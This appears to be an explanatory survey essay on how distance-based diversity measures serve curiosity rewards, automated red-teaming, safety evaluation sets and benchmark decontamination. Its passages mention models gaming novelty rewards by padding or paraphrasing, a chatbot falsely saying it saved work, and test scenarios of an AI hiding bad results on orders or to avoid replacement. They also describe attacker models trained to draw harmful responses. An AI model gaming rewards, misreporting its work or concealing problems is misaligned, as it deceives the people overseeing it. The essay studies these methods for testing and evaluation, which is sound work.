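A language model in training can exploit a novelty reward much as an agent in a maze can. Chen and colleagues' model did this by padding its solutions with unrelated text. After the researchers penalised the padding, people still rated the model's answers as at least as varied as an ordinary model's. But these ratings covered only overall variety, so they don't show how much of the gain came from new ideas rather than new wording.

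Rewarding distinct answers instead of embedding distance could remove part of the incentive to reword. With an equivalence classifier like the one in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, a paraphrase would earn nothing if the classifier detected it. But such classifiers make mistakes, and a model trained against one for long enough could learn to write paraphrases that the classifier labels as new answers.

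### Does the brain compute a distance?

People can look at thousands of photographs for a few seconds each and later pick out the ones they have seen. Jaegle and colleagues review evidence on how primates might do this. Much of it concerns the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area that represents objects and scenes. Its neurons respond less strongly to an image the animal has seen before, an effect called repetition suppression.

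The responses of all these neurons form a vector, rather like an embedding. According to the review, the vector's direction represents what the image shows, and its length represents how new the image is. If two neurons fire 30 and 40 times in response to a new photograph, and familiarity reduces both responses by a tenth, they then fire 27 and 36 times. The vector's length falls from 50 to 45, but its direction stays the same. Cosine distance ignores length, so the distance between the two responses is 0 even though the photograph has become less new.

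On this account, experience changes the neurons, and the strength of their response to an image then indicates how familiar it is. The brain doesn't need to compare the image with every stored one. Random network distillation is broadly similar, because it stores its record of the past in the weights of a network.

Repetition suppression partly carries over to images that resemble a familiar one, for instance in shape or an object's position, so the signal may behave like a distance even if no neuron calculates one. The neurons also remain sensitive to position, size and background. Jaegle and colleagues suggest that this lets the brain generalise novelty differently for different tasks, which a fixed distance can't do. But most of this evidence concerns whether an image has appeared before, and we can infer much less from it about whether a person would find a new image importantly different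 from the old ones.

### Learning progress instead of distance

Some researchers think that distance is the wrong basis for curiosity altogether. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, reviews the idea that people are most interested in things just beyond what they know, and that a curious learner should go where it is improving fastest. A simple measure is

learning progress = earlier error − recent error

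The error on the noisy television is 0.25 today and 0.25 tomorrow, so the agent makes no progress there. In a corridor where the error has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, progress is 0.3, and in a fully explored room progress is zero.

Oudeyer describes a robot surrounded by objects, some of which it could not learn to control. A ball lay out of reach, but the robot could move it with a toy crane, which it operated with a joystick. Random movements would rarely have moved the ball. The robot instead set its own goals and practised the ones where it was improving most. It first learned to control its hand, then discovered the joystick, then the crane, and was moving the ball within a few hours.

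*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines interest in terms of compression. Suppose a system has a compressed record B of everything it has experienced and meets a new object o. Let Kʳ(Bo) be the length of the shortest program that reproduces B and o within r steps of computation. The object is interesting if the system can expect this length to fall further as it spends more computation.

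Suppose a curious agent has a month of tide measurements. A table of random numbers and a table of the moon's phases might lie equally far from those measurements in some embedding space. The agent would still find the moon's phases far more interesting, because they could reveal a pattern that describes both the tides and the phases more briefly, while the random numbers would do nothing to shorten the record.

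Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that when there are too many states to visit, count-based novelty depends entirely on which states a model treats as the same. They add that most measures of progress come too late, because a system must study something before it can tell whether it was worth studying. They prove, under certain assumptions about how data arise, that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, and they found the same trend in three simple computing systems. A learner could therefore use recent progress to decide what to study next, but it might abandon a problem where progress comes only after a long effort.

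Learning progress has practical drawbacks too. Pathak and colleagues chose prediction error partly because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. The exact compression measure would require searching an enormous number of programs, so real systems have to approximate it. The *OMNI* experiments show that an agent can make steady progress on tasks that people consider pointless, such as collecting 7 pieces of wood after learning to collect 6.

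Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that a language model trained on human writing predicts what a person would want to learn next, which may not be what helps a machine with different knowledge and abilities. That is a strong reason to measure an agent's own progress if the aim is to make it more capable. But if the agent's job is to search a building for things its owner would want to know about, the most important thing it finds may be a change that teaches it nothing, such as a familiar door standing open at night.

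## What distances say about coverage in red-teaming and evaluation sets

Testers use red-teaming to find inputs that make a model fail. If they never try some kind of input, they find no failures of that kind, whether or not the model is safe on it. Suppose a chatbot fails on four kinds of request, and a program finds 1,000 failing prompts that all belong to one kind. The developers fix that kind, run the program again and find no failures, but the chatbot still fails on the other three.

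Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of case that a test reaches, and here it is only one in four. To calculate it, developers have to know what the four kinds are. They often don't, so they measure how far apart the prompts are and hope that distant prompts belong to different kinds.

### Rewarding distance from earlier prompts

One way to automate red-teaming is to train an attacker language model, rewarding it for every prompt that draws a harmful response from the model under test. The attacker soon learns to repeat whatever works. In 2024 Hong and colleagues tried to prevent this with curiosity-driven red-teaming, which also rewards prompts for being unlike earlier ones, much as an exploration bonus does. One of its rewards compares word sequences and another compares embeddings. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the embedding reward as the negative of a prompt's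 average cosine similarity to all earlier prompts. This ranks prompts in the same order as their mean distance to the whole reference set.

Zhao and colleagues show that this reward weakens as the history grows. Suppose a new prompt has a cosine distance of 0.8 from each of the 1,000 prompts in the history, so its mean distance is also 0.8. Once that prompt joins the history, an exact copy has a mean distance of 0.799. When the history contains 100 copies, the next one still gets 0.73. The attacker can collect almost the full reward by repeating one outlying prompt.

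DiveR-CT averages over only the k nearest earlier prompts. If k is 10, the average distance in this example falls to 0.72 when the history contains one copy of the prompt and to 0 when it contains ten. The method also counts all responses above a set level of harm as equally successful, which gives the attacker more freedom to vary its prompts.

Zhao and colleagues report that the resulting prompts were more varied on several measures than those of earlier methods. Models given safety training on these prompts also resisted attacks better than models trained on the earlier methods' prompts. The safety training result is more informative, since an attacker rewarded for distance should do well on measures of distance. But the nearest-neighbour reward only discourages copies that the encoder places close to earlier prompts, so it can still reward the attacker for rewording an old prompt.

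### A grid of categories and styles

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that prompts with distant embeddings may not differ in the ways that matter to testers. Testers care about the risk category, which is the kind of harm in the response, and the style, which is how the prompt presents its request. The paper lists 14 categories, such as privacy, hate and elections, and 11 styles, which form a grid of 154 cells.

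A safety classifier assigns each response a category and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. A language model assigns the prompt a style. Each cell keeps only the prompt whose response has the highest estimated probability of being unsafe. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt. The table shows coverage for three models under test.

| Source of the prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
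|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Attacker trained on example prompts | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| The same, with category and style labels | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Reward for success only (REINFORCE) | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets, using embedding diversity | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The new method covers nearly the whole grid, but it also trains its attackers to do so. Each attacker receives a category and a style to aim for, and its reward is

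reward = P(intended category) × P(intended style) × P(unsafe response)

The GFlowNets attacker had no such labels. Its lower coverage shows that embedding diversity did not lead it to every cell of this grid, but the new method's advantage might be smaller on a grid new to both methods.

The third row of the table isolates the effect of the labels. Adding them to the training examples raised coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with embedding diversity, starting from the attacker trained without labels, raised it by 6 to 14. Labelling which differences count was therefore at least as effective as rewarding distance, and probably much simpler.

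A cell counts as covered even if its best prompt rarely draws an unsafe response, so high coverage does not mean that the model under test failed in every cell. Wang and colleagues also report the sum of the probabilities over all cells. For Gemma, dividing this sum by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.12 for the existing datasets, 0.67 for GFlowNets and 0.62 for the new method. The new method's total against Gemma is higher than that of GFlowNets because it filled more cells, not because its prompts were stronger.

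The grid also depends on which model assigns the labels. When a different language model relabelled the styles, the totals for Llama fell from 102.2 to 96.2 for the new method and from 80.2 to 71.7 for GFlowNets, so the new method still led. This check used the same 11 styles and did not recalculate coverage. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of choosing other categories or styles to future work.

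### What a fixed grid cannot register

Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells users that it has saved their work when it hasn't. None of the 14 categories describes this failure. The classifier would either label the response safe or put it in a category that doesn't fit, and coverage could be 98% whether or not the test set includes a prompt that exposes the problem.

The grid can also hide variety inside a cell. Its category for non-violent crimes includes fraud, theft and hacking. One prompt about fraud fills the cell, even though a model that refuses to help with fraud and theft might still help with hacking. Splitting the category would reveal the gap and lower the coverage percentage for the same prompts, so the percentage means little without the list of categories.

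Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, object to predefined grids for a related reason. They have a language model rewrite prompts from the viewpoint of an imaginary person, whose background and motives can combine in ways that no list made in advance covers. Each of the 11 practitioners in their study was surprised by some of the prompts generated from their own descriptions of people.

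Their results also depend on which distances a score includes. When every prompt used the same expert persona, diversity based on shared words was 0.553 for one persona and 0.580 for another, compared with 0.592 without personas. But the embedding distance between the new prompts and the original ones was about the same as without personas. Both results can hold because prompts that all move equally far in the same direction end up far from where they started but no further from one another. Distance from the original prompts can therefore show that a search has changed them without showing that it has reached more kinds of failure.

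### Detecting a loss of variety during training

A distance may be more useful for comparing one attacker with itself over time. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used mean pairwise cosine distance in this way in a study from November 2026. An attacker and a defender trained against each other, and the attacker's only reward was for success. At regular intervals, it wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful behaviours. Tava averaged the distances between the prompts for each behaviour, then calculated

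diversity retained = total for the trained attacker / total for the untrained attacker

Comparing only prompts aimed at the same behaviour is sensible. If the score included pairs about different behaviours, differences in topic could hide a loss of variety in how the attacker approached each behaviour.

After 12 rounds of training, three separate runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity. Meanwhile, the share of behaviours on which the attacker's first prompt succeeded rose from at most 4% to 58–85%. Testers who looked only at the success rate would have thought the attacker was improving and missed the loss of diversity.

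Part of the fall in distance came from longer prompts. Even before training, the embeddings of long prompts were closer together than those of short ones, and by the end the average prompt was 1.16 to 2.07 times its original length. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the attackers retained 0.68 to 0.72 of their original distance, so the loss was still clear but its exact size was less certain. Tava also stopped training after seeing low intermediate results, which could make the final results look more conclusive than they are.

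The score is a poor guide to which kinds of attack remain. At the end of training, the three runs had retained 0.64, 0.60 and 0.62, yet their most common family of strategies made up 79%, 63% and 32% of successful prompts. In the third run, four families each had at least 17%. An attacker that mostly uses one family of strategies can thus get nearly the same score as one that uses four.

The labels in this comparison could share the encoder's errors, because Tava assigned each successful prompt to the nearest of seven short descriptions in the same embedding space, without human labels. Another weakness is that the prompts came from training rather than from the 26 test behaviours. A falling distance is a reasonable warning that an attacker has begun to repeat itself, but someone still has to read the prompts to find out which kinds of attack it has stopped trying.

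### A similarity cut-off for test scenarios

For similar reasons, developers want variety in evaluation sets, the fixed sets of test cases they write. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, built a system that generates scenarios to test whether a model will deceive people, manipulate its evaluations or evade oversight. The final set has 1,052 scenarios in seven risk categories.

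One language model drafts a scenario without seeing the earlier ones, and another reviews it. The system calculates the draft's cosine similarity to every approved scenario for the same risk and type of situation. The draft passes the diversity check only if the highest of these similarities is below 0.78, which means its nearest-neighbour distance is above 0.22. If it fails, a language model revises it. The published settings allow ten rounds of review "before accepting best attempt", so a few scenarios that exceed the similarity cut-off may have entered the set.

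Suppose the approved set contains a scenario in which an AI assistant at a hospital writes a report on a drug trial, and its manager tells it to leave out two bad reactions. The similarities in the table are invented.

| Draft | Similarity to the hospital scenario | Decision | New test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a shipping company, the head of operations tells an AI agent to omit three engine failures from a safety audit | 0.70 | accept | no |
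| At a bank, a director tells an AI agent to drop the worst complaints from a summary | 0.66 | accept | no |
| At the same hospital, the manager wants a complete report but mentions that a bad result would get the assistant replaced | 0.92 | reject | yes |

If the shipping and bank scenarios also have a similarity below 0.78 to each other, both enter the set. All three approved scenarios then test whether the model will hide bad news when a superior tells it to. The rejected draft tests whether it will do so to protect itself, which may be a much more serious failure. As with the mouldy apple, no cut-off could accept this draft and still reject the other two. (Someone testing how a model behaves in different industries might reasonably want the shipping and bank scenarios.)

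Kumarage and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their system looks for four common patterns, one of which is an instruction from a superior, and adds a short tag to the text before embedding it. The tags move scenarios with the same pattern closer together. The reviewing model is also instructed to reject further scenarios with a pattern once four or five approved ones share it. These measures could catch the shipping and bank scenarios, but only because the designers had listed the pattern they share. The tags add a few fixed categories to a distance score, so they would not help with a repeated pattern that nobody had noticed.

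The researchers also had to choose which parts of a scenario to embed. When they included its general description, the system rejected drafts after approving only four or five, because all scenarios about the same risk shared vocabulary. They therefore embedded only a short label and the prompt itself. Evidently, the same scenario can pass or fail depending on which parts of its text are embedded.

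The meaning of a 0.78 cut-off depends on the encoder. With SPECTER2, it would reject a typical pair of papers on unrelated problems as too similar. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) uses a different encoder and searches for possible paraphrases between 0.75 and 0.95. A developer could calibrate a cut-off by asking people which pairs of scenarios test the same thing. Kumarage and colleagues had two experts rate 70 scenarios on relevance, realism, effectiveness and their scoring checklists, but not on variety.

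### Rephrased questions that pass as new

Test questions should also be new to the model. If they were in its training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability, so developers search that data for copies. The training data is then the reference set. If it contains a disguised copy of a question but the search finds no match, the question is a case of false novelty.

A model can score much higher on a test after training on reworded copies of the questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rephrase the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Training Llama 2 13B on the rephrased questions raised its accuracy on the original test from 54.8% to 85.9%.

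They then tested whether different methods could recognise the copies. For each of three subjects, they used 100 pairs of a question and its rephrasing, and 100 random pairs. Two encoders flagged any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and an LLM judge compared the questions directly. The table shows F1 scores, where random guessing would give 0.5.

| Copies to detect | English encoder | Multilingual encoder | LLM judge |
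|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, rephrased | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Sociology, rephrased | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| US history, rephrased | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| Algebra, in Chinese | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| US history, in Chinese | 0.000 | 0.985 | 0.980 |

The English encoder did slightly better than the judge on rephrased algebra and sociology, but it missed almost all the translations. The multilingual encoder failed on rephrased history questions. The judge's main advantage was that it worked about equally well on everything, never scoring below 0.94.

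Yang and colleagues also found that no single cut-off suited all the subjects. Algebra questions resemble one another, so a cut-off of 0.4 flags many that are merely related. A cut-off of 0.8 works for algebra but misses rephrased sociology questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of data used to train the language model Olmo 3. They looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve a particular test question, even if the wording was quite different. This criterion is a form of functional equivalence, though a training example could also count if it posed a more general problem. An encoder found the closest candidates and an LLM judge decided which were duplicates.

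The share of duplicates rose steeply with similarity and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. High similarity was therefore a useful sign of duplication, but at least 15% of the closest candidates were not duplicates. For CodeForces, a set of programming problems, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the questions, while 75.9% had a duplicate among their 100 closest matches. So for more than half of the questions with a known duplicate, the closest match was not a duplicate.

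The researchers also tested filters like those developers use to clean training data. On MBPP, a set of simpler programming problems, a filter that removed items with a similarity of at least 0.8 under another encoder caught 0.20% of the known duplicates. All the filters together caught 0.57%. In this study, embeddings were good at finding candidates but bad at making the final decision on whether two items were the same.

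Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of equivalent or exact copies, but for CodeForces it missed 30.4% of the pairs in which one problem was only part of the other. It also could not find duplicates that the encoder had ranked too low to become candidates, so the true number of duplicates is probably higher.

In another experiment, training on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, even on the other half. Training on the non-duplicates with the closest embeddings hardly changed it. This suggests that merely similar items help a model less than duplicates do. But the closest non-duplicates had a similarity of only about 0.4, so the experiment is weaker evidence about those with a similarity of 0.8 or more.

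Even people may disagree about what counts as a copy. Yang and colleagues found a test question about family members' ages that differed from a training question only in its names and numbers. Someone testing arithmetic might accept the test question as new, but someone testing whether a model can work out a method for itself probably would not.

### Redundant questions in a benchmark

A benchmark with thousands of questions may measure fewer things than its size suggests. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) define text redundancy as the similarity of two questions' embeddings, and ranking redundancy as the correlation between models' results on them. If two of four models answer both questions correctly and the other two get both wrong, the correlation is 1. If instead only one model from each pair answers the second question correctly, it is 0. The researchers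 argue that each measure misses some overlaps that the other finds.

Their method removes questions that are redundant by either measure, then searches for a small subset that predicts each model's score on the full benchmark. With 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prediction error was 0.86, compared with 1.95 for 200 random questions. *DualEval* (2026) found that the most informative 10% of questions, meaning those that best separate models of similar ability, gave almost the same ranking of models as the full set, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95.

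Whole benchmarks overlap as well. According to *BenchScope* (2026), a leaderboard with six benchmark scores behaves like about two independent measurements. Its measure, the participation ratio, reads as an effective number of tests, much as the Vendi Score reads as an effective number of items. For two tests with equal spread and a correlation of r, it is

effective number of tests = 2 / (1 + r²)

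Two of the six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96, so by this formula they together count as about 1.04 tests. *BenchScope* also found that a benchmark's breadth depended on how its tasks differed in structure, not on how varied its topics were. An embedding that mainly separates topics could therefore give a high diversity score to a benchmark that measures very little beyond general ability.

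Such correlations are easy to overstate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that 127 of 132 benchmarks had an absolute correlation of at least 0.85 with another benchmark. But it warns that almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the data cover only a few models with similar abilities. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, recommends keeping the full benchmark if the rankings change from one group of models to another.

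A larger problem with using these methods for safety tests is that they can remove questions needed for coverage. *DualEval* suggests retiring the least informative questions, and a question that every current model answers correctly does nothing to rank them. Suppose one question in 1,000 checks whether a model warns about a deadly combination of medicines, and all 50 models tested so far give the warning. Removing that question would leave the ranking unchanged, but the benchmark could no longer detect a future model that fails to warn.

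### Choosing a measure of coverage

Of distances, fixed categories and LLM judges, only fixed categories let testers measure coverage as a share of a known total. If 150 of 154 cells contain a prompt, testers can name the four empty ones and try to fill them. A mean pairwise distance of 0.4 doesn't show where the gaps are, and there is no agreed distance at which a set is complete. In EmbDivBench, Su and colleagues could test whether diversity scores detected more topics only because they already knew the topics.

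Distances can be measured without a list of expected failures, so they can in principle draw attention to one that nobody expected. But they don't measure whether a difference matters, and they may miss the failure altogether. In Silcock and Löwe's hate speech experiment, selecting comments by distance was no better than random selection at finding attacks on religions that were absent from the starting examples.

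An LLM judge can follow a written rule, such as whether two scenarios test the same decision, and can recognise a repeated idea in a new setting. The rule makes the basis of comparison explicit, as Goodman thought it should be, though the judge may not apply it correctly. The number of comparisons is another obstacle. Comparing all 1,052 of Kumarage and colleagues' scenarios with one another would take 552,826 judgements. Comparing each with its ten nearest neighbours would take at most 10,520, which is why Yang and colleagues and Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to choose candidates and a judge to decide. This works well for removing duplicates but less well for finding gaps, because the judge is given only existing items, not the missing ones.

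For red-teaming, combining all three seems most sensible. Testers could use categories to look for known gaps, distances to find prompts that fit the categories poorly, and a judge to sort those prompts before people read them. They could test this process by removing one known kind of failure from the list and counting how many of its prompts still reach a person. However, failures that no one has recognised yet may be harder to find than the one removed for the test.
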